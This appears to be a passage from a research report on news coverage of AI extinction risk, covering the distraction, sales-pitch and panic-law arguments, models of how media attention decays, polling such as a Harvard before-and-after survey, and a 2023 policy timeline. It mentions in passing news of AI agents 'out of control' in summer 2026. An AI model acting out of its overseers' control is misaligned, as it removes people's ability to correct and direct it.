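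The experiments cannot show what happens inside institutions. A respondent can rate every risk highly, but an editor has only one front page and a legislative committee has limited time. Five headlines are also far less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's post. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how coverage affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

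The evidence that extinction coverage distracts institutions from present harms is patchy. President Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced systems. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which both study present harms, larger grants than it had in 2021. But at Britain's summit that November, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with the most advanced systems, and one with harm to society. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems. The article itself argues that a focus on extinction reflects the worries of rich countries, while misinformation was already doing damage in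 Kenya before today's chatbots existed.

Coverage of extinction might even help people who campaign on present harms, if it prompts discussion of AI in general, as the articles in King and colleagues' experiment prompted discussion of their policy areas. A committee that meets to discuss extinction may also ask about deepfakes. The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about public opinion and largely untested for newsrooms and legislatures. Nobody seems to have compared hearing agendas or the work of AI reporters before, during and after a peak in extinction coverage.

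### Extinction as a sales pitch

Extinction coverage can also harm the public by making AI companies richer. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering share listings that could value them at a trillion dollars, and that such prices require an extraordinarily powerful technology. If software could wipe out civilisation, it could presumably also do routine office work. He says a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", and it can work as advertising even if nobody intends it to.

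An opinion writer in Mint cites the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 as a precedent. The scandal was about the use of Facebook to influence American voters, but the writer argues that it also showed advertisers how persuasive Facebook could be, which made the company's $5 billion fine almost an investment.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks a decade of extinction warnings has on balance made the leading companies wealthier and more powerful. Whenever people scream that AI will kill everyone, he writes, "VCs toss in billions more". In an earlier essay, he extended the argument to governments as customers. Pete Hegseth, the head of the US Defense Department, clashed with Anthropic when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted letting its AI be used for mass surveillance and for drones with no human in control. Hegseth then turned to OpenAI.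 Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because years of dramatic claims had convinced Washington that the technology was vital to the nation.

The press may add to the companies' authority through its choice of experts. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat industry insiders with wide-eyed credulity and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

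The evidence is against a cruder version of the argument, which holds that the companies do not believe their own warnings. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* cites a survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. Results vary with the question, and Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey with a median of 5%. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. Marcus also accepts that many insiders mean what they say. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him calling Coxon's account exaggerated but a "disconcerting (and plausible)" view of how the companies think.

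A sincere warning can still attract investors, however, so sincerity does not answer Serazio. His argument is weaker on cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes a simpler explanation for why fear and investment rose together. ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made more people afraid of it. Neither Marcus nor Serazio shows that bursts of warnings sped up investment. Extinction talk might also put off as many customers as it attracts, since Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular".

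Readers can infer little from a company's warning alone. According to yomoyomo, Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, says that advanced AI may pose an existential risk. This statement could impress investors or frighten them. It could also protect Anthropic in court, since firms disclose risks partly to defend themselves against later lawsuits.

### A panic that leads to bad laws

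Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who called 2023 the year of AI panic, gives the most detailed account of how the press and wealthy donors spread the extinction claim. Her Freethink article, *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, begins with what editors gain from such coverage. A *Guardian* journalist reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI drew five times as many readers as one on best cases. An essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. In a study of British headlines from early 2023, only 13% concerned positive uses of AI.

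These figures show that frightening stories attract an audience, but an accurate warning would attract one too. Weiss-Blatt's stronger point is that reporters rarely mention three donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who she says were responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She wants journalists to say who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. That is good advice whether or not the warnings are right, and reporters could apply it equally to the industry's critics and lobbyists.

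In Techdirt she attributed nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds to Elon Musk. In Freethink she says the institute received more than half a billion dollars from a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. Both can be true only if the 90% excludes that donation, because Musk would otherwise have had to give several billion dollars.

In her view, the harm lies in the proposals that follow the coverage, such as surveillance of computers, bans on open-source models, criminal liability for developers and air strikes on data centres. But these are only proposals, and her remark that stringent bills appeared "shortly after" the headlines of 2023 doesn't show that the headlines caused them. Bode agrees that the coverage is a panic but disagrees that it has produced too much law. He looked at the September 2026 peak and concluded that no regulation in the public interest had passed or would pass.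 He does expect laws that protect the big companies to follow in 2027.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more principled reason to fear bad laws in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of extinction risk don't come from a validated method. The estimates differ enormously. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts nine forecasters, who saw a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, with a larger group that saw a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper that such forecasts do more harm than good.

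This is a good reason to distrust any law justified by a particular percentage. It is a weaker reason to oppose measures such as safety testing, which a legislator can support for fear of cyberattacks alone. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk appears, it may be too late to act.

Many critics suspect that the laws resulting from this coverage will serve AI companies. Jeff Jarvis, a journalist whose views yomoyomo summarises, fears that uncritical reporting of executives' warnings will lead to rules that suit them and keep competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture. It is hard to detect from speeches, because an executive who fears AI and one who wants to exclude rivals would both ask for regulation. Their responses to a specific proposed rule should differ. A company that wants to exclude rivals should favour licences and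 paperwork that small firms cannot afford, but resist limits on its own most advanced work, which a company that fears its own systems should accept.

The companies' actions so far do not fit either description neatly. In 2024, California considered a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models. OpenAI opposed it, although its chief executive had signed the extinction statement. Meta, whose chief AI scientist dismissed the danger, also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI's opposition counts against the claim that it wanted regulation of any kind, though it may have wanted a different rule. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* also describes technology executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation, which looks like ordinary self-interest.

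Anthropic's conduct in autumn 2026 is similarly mixed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic let four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spend 11 weeks at the company, and promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It then redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors. Anthropic can also withdraw the access, which it could not do if a law required the company to provide it.

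Talk of plots obscures another possibility, which Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, that the warnings are sincere, wrong and bad for AI safety. If so, the motives behind the warnings hardly matter.

### Alarms that wear out

Marcus says society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even ten or twenty years would not be long to prepare. He also worries about a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do whatever people can do). If people have heard several times that disaster is two years away, they may ignore a later warning that is correct.

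Officials in Washington have already dismissed warnings about AI because one product fell short of expectations. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, then the Trump administration's chief adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong", as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports. One disappointing product could not prove that, and AI development has since sped up. A November 2026 METR report found that development at Anthropic was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years.

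Sceptics can draw on a long history of apocalyptic predictions. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming among the dangers that people expected to end civilisation. It remarks that demand for such apocalypses far exceeds supply, but also says that each prediction deserves separate evaluation. The list is less informative than it looks. Nobody would be alive to record an extinction warning that came true, so every past example is bound to be a failure. Some dangers may also have receded because people took them seriously.

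Warnings with near dates are accumulating. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo's view that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, will happen in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months, by May 2027, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. According to Mother Jones, most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away, so Christiano's view is an outlier, but views like his make headlines.

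If May 2027 passes without disaster, Christiano will not have been wrong, because he gave a probability and not a prediction. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that a sound forecaster's 10% warnings come true one time in ten while an unsound one's never do. After one warning with no disaster, the listener's confidence that the forecaster is sound should fall from 50% to about 47%. After five separate warnings with no disaster, it should still be about 37%. If the forecaster had instead said that disaster would definitely happen, a single miss should reduce that confidence to zero. Headlines can turn a stated probability into a definite prediction, which is a danger for advocates.

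Research on weather warnings offers mixed evidence about how people react to false alarms in practice. Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher rates of false alarms. Dow and Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), studied residents of the Carolinas during two hurricanes in one season and found that an earlier false alarm did little to discourage evacuation.

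Neither result carries over easily to AI. Tornado warnings come from one official source, expire within the hour and are meant to get people to take shelter, while extinction warnings come from many rival sources, run for years and are meant to get governments to restrain a powerful industry. People can also see a hurricane turn away at the last moment, whereas an AI disaster that doesn't happen leaves no sign of how close it was. The tornado study makes the loss of credibility plausible, but neither study can show how many missed dates would cause it.

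Advocates could avoid near dates, or attach them to events that outsiders can check, such as the speed of AI research. But someone who expects disaster by 2030 would mislead the public by leaving the date out. Calm, well-supported warnings don't reliably work either. In their essay on the safety movement, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory pandemic and put the cost of preparing at $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels had made recommendations since the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Even after Covid-19, preparedness received only a fraction of the money needed.

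### The facts in dispute

Campaigners, specialists and critics disagree about values, but they also make different assumptions about three things that researchers can investigate.

The argument that extinction coverage distracts from present harms depends partly on how fast attention fades. If coverage falls back to its baseline within days, extinction stories have little time to crowd out coverage of present harms, and the case for preparing in advance is stronger. If each peak leaves the baseline higher, publicity has lasting value, but the distraction argument is also stronger.

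Another question is whether peaks in coverage coincide with policy windows. Both the panicked laws that Weiss-Blatt fears and the shutdown that MIRI hopes for require an open window. A peak outside a policy window would produce neither, but it would still reduce the public's patience if the alarm proved false.

The last question is how ridicule affects the people who raise the alarm. If mocking coverage makes officials avoid them, speaking bluntly loses them influence, and each predicted date that passes without a catastrophe would invite more ridicule. If officials ignore the mockery, or if it introduces the claim to people who would not otherwise have heard it, advocates have less reason to soften what they say.

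## How fast attention fades and whether public concern fades with it

How long a peak in media attention lasts matters to anyone who hopes to use it to influence policy. After a seven-week recess, a legislator may find that journalists have stopped covering extinction risk and that voters have forgotten it. Or voters may still be frightened but now care more about something else. Researchers can track coverage by counting articles, but they need surveys to learn what voters still think.

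### Ways to measure attention

The most direct measure of coverage is the number of articles, but a raw count can be badly wrong. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, searched 18 popular English-language news sites and retrieved 15,539 articles from the twelve months around ChatGPT's launch. They removed 4,827 as duplicates or near-duplicates and another 4,525 because their text never mentioned AI. Their final set had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, so the raw count was more than two and a half times the final one.

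Counts also miss much of the press. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found the addresses of 178,172 articles in six countries but could retrieve the text of only 31,252, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls or sign-up pages. Legislators and their staff may well read the newspapers that such studies leave out. Counts also give a front-page investigation the same weight as a two-paragraph brief, and they don't measure readership.

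Search interest is closer to what the public does. Google Trends, the usual source, shows a search term's popularity relative to its peak in the chosen period, not the number of people who searched. A very large peak in 2026 would therefore make the 2023 peaks look small on the same chart, even if as many people searched in 2023 as was thought at the time. The chart also doesn't show whether people searched out of fear or amusement.

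Wikipedia publishes daily page views for each article, which makes them convenient for studying how interest fades, but they partly depend on news coverage. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, cite a survey in which 30% of respondents had come to a Wikipedia page because of something in the mass media, and 13% because of a current event. Page views also leave out people who heard a story on television and did not look it up.

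Broadcast time, measured in minutes on air, reflects how prominent a story is, which an article count misses. A ten-minute lead story on the evening news counts for more than a twenty-second item. But broadcast time leaves out podcasts and online video, where many of the longest interviews about extinction risk appear.

Extinction coverage is also hard to measure because the count depends on the search words. Nerlich searched for articles that paired AI with "existential risk" and found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, including the British articles mentioned earlier. Her search would miss an article that said AI might kill everyone but never used the phrase, and would include one about AI as an existential risk to local newspapers. Her totals show that interest picked up from around 2017, well before ChatGPT, but they are running totals, which never go down, so they cannot show how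 fast interest faded after any event.

### The half-life of a peak

The simplest model of a peak assumes that coverage above the baseline shrinks by the same proportion every day:

coverage = baseline + excess × e^(−λt)

The excess is how far coverage stood above the baseline at its peak, t is the number of days since the peak, and λ (lambda) is the decay rate. The half-life, which is the time coverage above the baseline takes to fall by half, is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

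Suppose, with invented numbers, that news sites normally publish 100 articles a day on AI extinction, 1,000 on the peak day, and 325 fourteen days later. The excess over the normal level has fallen from 900 to 225, so it has halved twice in 14 days. The half-life is therefore 7 days, and λ is about 0.099. After another 14 days, the excess should fall to about 56, for a total of about 156 articles a day.

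It is easy to get the half-life wrong by forgetting the baseline. Treating the whole fall from 1,000 to 325 as decay toward zero would give a half-life of 8.6 days and imply that coverage eventually disappears.

The harder problem is that nobody knows the new baseline while a peak is still fading. Suppose the same invented event permanently doubled the usual level of coverage, from 100 articles a day to 200. In that case, the excess fell from 800 to 125 in 14 days, a half-life of only 5.2 days. This version and the one with an unchanged baseline both fit the counts for the day of the peak and for day 14. By day 28 they differ by about 60 articles a day, which ordinary variation in the news could easily hide. After eight weeks they differ by nearly 100. So a researcher with only two or three weeks of data cannot tell slow fading to the old level from fast fading to a higher one, although the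 difference matters a great deal to an organisation deciding whether publicity has lasting value.

Attention to a single article can have a very short half-life. The fall in page views in King and colleagues' experiment implies a half-life of about 1.1 days, assuming views were falling towards zero. A peak in attention lasts longer because outlets keep publishing new articles about the same event.

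### Why a single half-life misleads

Attention usually drops steeply and then declines slowly. In *The Universal Decay of Collective Memory and Attention*, Candia, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2019) found that the sum of two exponentials, one fast and one slow, fitted attention to cultural products better than a single exponential did. The products they studied included scientific papers, patents, songs, films and biographies.

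They explain the two speeds by two kinds of memory. People keep communicative memory alive by talking to one another, while cultural memory depends on records such as books and archives. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020) sets out the same kind of model. All the attention, N, starts in communicative memory. People forget it from there at rate p, and transfer some of it to cultural memory at rate r. From cultural memory they forget it at a rate q. Communicative memory therefore shrinks at the combined rate p + r, while cultural memory gains what people transfer and loses what they forget. Adding the two together gives the attention left at time t:

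S(t) = N/(p + r − q) × [(p − q)e^(−(p + r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

If q is much smaller than p, the first term in the square brackets soon vanishes while the second barely changes, so how much attention remains after the early drop depends mainly on r. In these terms, MIRI's plan to lead people from a talk show to a book and then a newsletter is an attempt to raise r.

Fitting a single exponential curve to early coverage can greatly underestimate how long attention lasts. In an invented example, coverage peaks at 900 extra articles a day, with 800 in a component that halves every 2 days and 100 in one that halves every 60 days. After a week, about 163 extra articles a day remain. A single exponential fitted to that week would give a half-life of 2.8 days and predict almost no extra articles after two months, when there would still be 50 a day.

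Candia and colleagues estimate that music stays in communicative memory for about 5.6 years and biographies for 20 to 30 years. These timescales do not apply to news. Igarashi and colleagues point out that a model built on yearly data is of little use for studying daily changes.

They therefore studied daily views of English Wikipedia articles about earthquakes, aviation accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of notable people, over the 300 days after each event. Their model also has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part decays exponentially at around 0.4 a day, a half-life of about 1.7 days. The slow part is a power law, in which interest falls by the same proportion each time the number of days since the peak doubles. With their typical exponent of about 0.3, this part falls by roughly a fifth between day 10 and day 20, and by a fifth of what remains between day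 20 and day 40. It reaches half its day 10 level at about day 100.

The slow part overtook the fast part 10 or 11 days after the peak in all five categories. Igarashi and colleagues suggest that most visitors are interested only briefly, while a smaller group stays interested for longer. This is an assumption of the model, since page views do not identify visitors. Other two-speed curves fitted nearly as well, and a rival curve fitted slightly better for two of the five categories. The evidence for a steep drop and a long tail is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular formula.

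News coverage of people who have died follows a similar course. West, Leskovec and Potts (2021), in *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media*, tracked mentions of 2,362 public figures who died between 2009 and 2014. In the news, the typical person's mentions rose to about 95 times their usual level. On average, the extra coverage fell below the person's steady level after 14 days, and after a month it made up only a quarter of the person's total coverage. Compared with before the death, the median person had no lasting rise in news mentions and a lasting rise of only 3.8% on Twitter.

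Unlike the median person, about 7% of the people had a large rise in news coverage that lasted for the rest of the year, and most of them had already been well known. West and colleagues also found that lasting rises were largest for artists and smallest for leaders.

Studies of deaths and disasters are an imperfect guide to how attention to AI fades. Someone who has died seldom makes further news, whereas AI companies release new products and have new accidents every few weeks. The studies are best read as estimates of how fast attention fades when nothing else happens. By those estimates, an advocate has about two weeks before most of the extra attention from a single event is gone.

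Attention may fade faster now than when these researchers collected their data. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) examined the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter, hour by hour. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. The peaks stayed the same height, but attention rose and fell more steeply. Google searches, Reddit comments and cinema ticket sales showed similar changes.

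One explanation for how fast attention fades is that topics compete for a limited amount of it. A topic grows as people imitate one another, becomes boring as they consume more of it, and then loses out to a newer topic. In a model of this process, when people produce and consume content faster, peaks in attention become briefer but stay the same height. This would make campaigning harder, because legislatures have not sped up too.

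However, a hashtag can drop out of the top 50 when its rivals grow, even if its own use stays constant, so time in the top 50 is not a half-life. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found almost no acceleration in Wikipedia traffic or scientific citations, and they did not study news articles. Their Twitter data also end a decade before Coxon's post.

### What researchers have counted for AI

Nobody seems to have published a half-life for extinction coverage, after either the 2023 peaks or September 2026. For Coxon's resignation, the closest thing to a time series is the pair of view counts for his post. They imply about 75 million views a day for the first two days, then 3 or 4 million a day for most of the next week. These figures cover one post on one platform, and newspapers and broadcasters may have kept covering the story long after most X users stopped viewing the post.

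Studies of AI news in general are more thorough, and the largest change they record followed the launch of ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues report in their abstract that media attention rose tenfold in the six months after the launch, but the figures in their paper show a smaller rise, from 132 articles a month to 842, or a little over six times. Even this may be somewhat too high, since they gathered the articles through Google, which may favour recent results.

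They also used a computer model to label the kinds of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or something at risk. Labels related to danger, which also covered crime, weapons and deception, rose from 1.76% of all labels before the launch to 2.19% after it. The share of articles with at least one such label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

These changes in proportion are modest, but they apply to a much larger number of articles. Multiplying the two shows that articles touching on danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Nearly all of that growth came from the increase in AI coverage as a whole, rather than from journalists becoming gloomier. Readers who noticed a sudden rise in frightening stories about AI in spring 2023 were right, but other kinds of AI stories had also become more common.

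The change in tone looked bigger when two people read 400 sentences that contained danger labels, half from before the launch and half from after. They judged that AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, but broad or unspecified threats also about doubled, to roughly 30% of the later sentences. Some of these may have been extinction warnings, but Ryazanov and colleagues did not count extinction separately.

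The study period ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement. It therefore covers the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the statement, and it ended too early to show that spring's coverage fading.

Extinction was a small part of the Swedish debate about AI, even at the debate's height. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues read 74 opinion articles about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Thirty-one made an argument about short-term risks, such as biased policing software, and 11 about long-term risks, a category that included existential threats and other hypothetical scenarios. The other 32 did not make risk a central point. Articles on both kinds of risk became more frequent after ChatGPT's release, but those on short-term risks increased more.

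Academics wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk and co-wrote two more with people in industry. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 alone, and with numbers this small, a single persistent author can look like a national trend. Politicians wrote 14 articles in the sample, none of them about long-term risk. The study suggests that the Swedish peak reached the opinion pages without prompting politicians to write about extinction there.

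Allaham and colleagues looked more broadly at which risks get covered, using articles published in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the harms in each article and sort them into seven categories. An article could belong to several categories. Among American articles that reported harms, 37.3% dealt with socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31.1% with malicious use, and only 20.0% with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

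Allaham and colleagues had no separate category for extinction and counted it under safety and failures, along with chatbots that work badly. Within this category, right-leaning outlets in the United States tended to write about mass harm, extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about systems that were unreliable or easy to misuse. A rise in "AI safety" stories could therefore mean more talk of extinction or more complaints about poor products, depending on the outlet. The researchers also combined nearly three years of articles in each percentage, so their figures cannot show what happened after a particular peak.

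Reports of actual incidents give some sense of how attention moves from one AI problem to another. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. Some themes took a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. One would expect coverage of extinction risk to come and go too, because it depends on occasional dramatic events, but the OECD's monitor records harms and hazards, not warnings about human extinction.

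The total number of incident reports has grown, but so has all other news about AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation about the OECD's incident monitor, reports that incidents have remained a stable proportion of the AI events it detects. A note on the monitor's website says that they have fallen as a share of AI news. The difference may come from the period or the method of counting. Neither source reports that incidents have grown as a share, so a chart of raw counts would exaggerate how much more prominent they had become. Raw counts of stories about extinction risk could mislead in the same way.

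### Concern and salience

People can stay worried about something after they stop reading about it. Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are, while salience is how much an issue weighs against others, for example when they decide how to vote. A woman who tells a pollster that AI might well kill everyone may still choose her senator for his views on electricity bills. Her concern about AI is high but its salience to her is low, so a politician who wants to be re-elected has little reason to act on her concern.

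There are reasons to expect salience to follow the news more closely than concern does. In a classic 1972 study of agenda-setting, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw argued that the news media influence which subjects people think about more than what they think of them. Bruinsma and colleagues describe a later Swedish study by Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck, in which the public came to see issues as more important over time if the traditional news media covered them more, except when the issues were low on the media's agenda. If the finding applies to AI, the public should see extinction risk as more important during a peak in coverage and less important afterwards, and the few articles published between peaks should make no difference.

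To test whether concern lasts, a pollster has to ask the same kind of people the same question before a peak in media attention, during it and some months later. A change in the wording or in who answers can move the results more than the event did.

Pollsters have reused the exact words of the May 2023 extinction statement, which calls for the risk to be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) lists two earlier surveys that asked whether people agreed with it. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. Kestin and Soares used the same sentence in their own survey at a Harvard talk in March 2026, and 93% of respondents agreed before the talk.

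These three numbers can't show a trend in public concern, because voters, students and people who choose to spend an evening hearing about extinction are different groups. A chart of the numbers would show concern falling sharply after the 2023 peaks and then rising sharply, but any real change in opinion over those three years could have gone in either direction.

The sentence is also a poor test of salience, because people can agree that extinction risk should be a priority without giving up any other priority. They can also agree with a dozen similar sentences about other dangers. Questions that make people choose are better, such as which problem facing the country is the most important or, in exit polls, what decided their vote.

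### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

The Harvard talk is a rare case in which researchers asked the same people about extinction before and after they heard the argument that AI could cause it. Soares spent about 13 minutes summarising the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

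About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that the companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the shift look larger than it was. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range as its value. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which counts as 20 points even if only a few people changed their answers. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Sixty-one per cent of respondents did not change their answer, while 29 people went up and six went down.

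People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who said they had heard "a little" about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Two people are far too few to show that experts find the argument weaker when they hear it again. But the pattern suggests that coverage might change more minds among newcomers than among people who already follow AI, a group that probably includes many of the officials who work on it.

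People who choose to attend a talk with this title are likely to take the idea seriously already. Their starting median of 50% was ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though the researchers were not told to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Those who left early or skipped the second survey may have been the least persuaded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some respondents may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after hearing the talk, which one of the two had given.

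The bigger limitation is that the second survey took place at the event. It shows that an hour of argument can change what some people say that evening, but without another survey a month or a year later, it cannot show whether the change lasted. An hour with the author of a book is also much more exposure to the arguments than most people get during a peak in coverage, when many see a headline and a few minutes of television.

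### Whether peaks leave a higher baseline

ChatGPT probably raised the baseline for AI coverage in general. The rise that Ryazanov and colleagues found was an average over six months, not a spike of a few days, and the OECD's monitor has continued to record growing numbers of AI incidents. But growth in coverage has reversed before, so the higher baseline may not be permanent. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier work by Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman, which found that AI reporting in prominent American and British outlets had declined since 2018.

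The evidence is much weaker for extinction coverage. The study of public figures does not support Downs's expectation that a peak can raise the baseline, since coverage of most of them returned to its old level within weeks. The modest response to Jan Leike's warning in 2024 and to Mrinank Sharma's in early 2026 also suggests that the peaks of 2023 did not create a large audience for later warnings. But two posts are limited evidence, and the response to both would be compatible with a small rise in the baseline.

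Peaks in coverage that come close together are hard to separate. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and his warnings made the news in spring 2023, about six weeks after the pause letter and four weeks before the extinction statement. If the fast part of the decay takes around two weeks, there was just enough time for coverage to fall between these events, but not enough to learn where it would have settled. Separating peaks was even harder in the summer of 2026, because there was so much news of AI agents out of control that coverage was probably already well above its usual level when Coxon resigned.

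A higher baseline also wouldn't prove that the earlier peak caused it. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026 and many more people used them, so journalists would have had more reason to write about the dangers even if nobody had signed a letter. Policy may also drive news coverage. Bruinsma and colleagues describe research by Lu Xian and others in which coverage of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, jumped at the time of major technical advances and policy debates. Some of what looks like lasting public attention may be journalists reporting on governments that were going to act anyway.

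Campaigners planning for the next peak would do best to assume that most of the extra coverage will disappear within about two weeks unless something new happens, and not to count on a lasting rise. They would be wrong to assume that public concern will fade as quickly, because people who became frightened in September 2026 may stay frightened for years. But politicians will hear less about their fear once the subject has left the news.

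## Did the 2023 peaks lead to policy?

Governments took more action on advanced AI in 2023 than in any earlier year, and advocates can point to a public warning a few weeks before most of those actions. Wiblin said at the time that extinction fears had "largely won the public debate", a remark Techdirt quotes with alarm. But some of the actions that people credit to the warnings came before them.

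| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | British ministers promise a taskforce on large AI models. |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute dates its pause letter. |
| 24 April | Britain gives the taskforce £100 million. |
| 4 May | The White House meets four AI chief executives. |
| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies to a Senate subcommittee. |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. |
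| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement. |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety. |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House. |
| 13 September | The Senate holds the first of nine AI Insight Forums. |
| 30 October | President Biden signs his executive order on AI. |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park and sign a declaration. |
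| 17–21 November | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who then returns. |
| 8 December | EU negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act. |

The extinction statement cannot have led to any of the steps above it in the table, because they came first. The pause letter might have led to some of them, but not to the promise of a British taskforce, which was made before the letter. ChatGPT was released before all of these steps, and politicians could worry about a chatbot used by millions of people without reading either document.

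### What the signatories wanted

No major AI company announced a pause after the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried*, a project for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and some thought it was the wrong request. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

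Signatories wanted the letter to draw attention. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who disagreed with both its request and its reasons, expected the famous names at the top to give it public impact. Alan Winfield, a robot ethicist, hoped it would reach regulators, who he thought could make a difference in a way that a thousand signatures could not. Joe Kwon, who worked on making AI models behave as expected, would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed. Another signatory, Peter Reiner, thought it gave companies an excuse to be cautious.

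A large majority of the signatories who replied did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. They talked about misinformation, convincing phishing emails, people's attachment to chatbots, and weapons. So it would have been badly misleading to treat the signatures as a count of experts who feared extinction.

The sample was small, and people who answer such emails may have unusual reasons for signing. Struckman and Kupiec also asked after the letter had drawn enormous publicity but had not brought about a pause, when signatories had a reason to say that publicity had been the goal. Still, several admitted that they disagreed with the letter they had signed, and they are unlikely to have invented something so unflattering.

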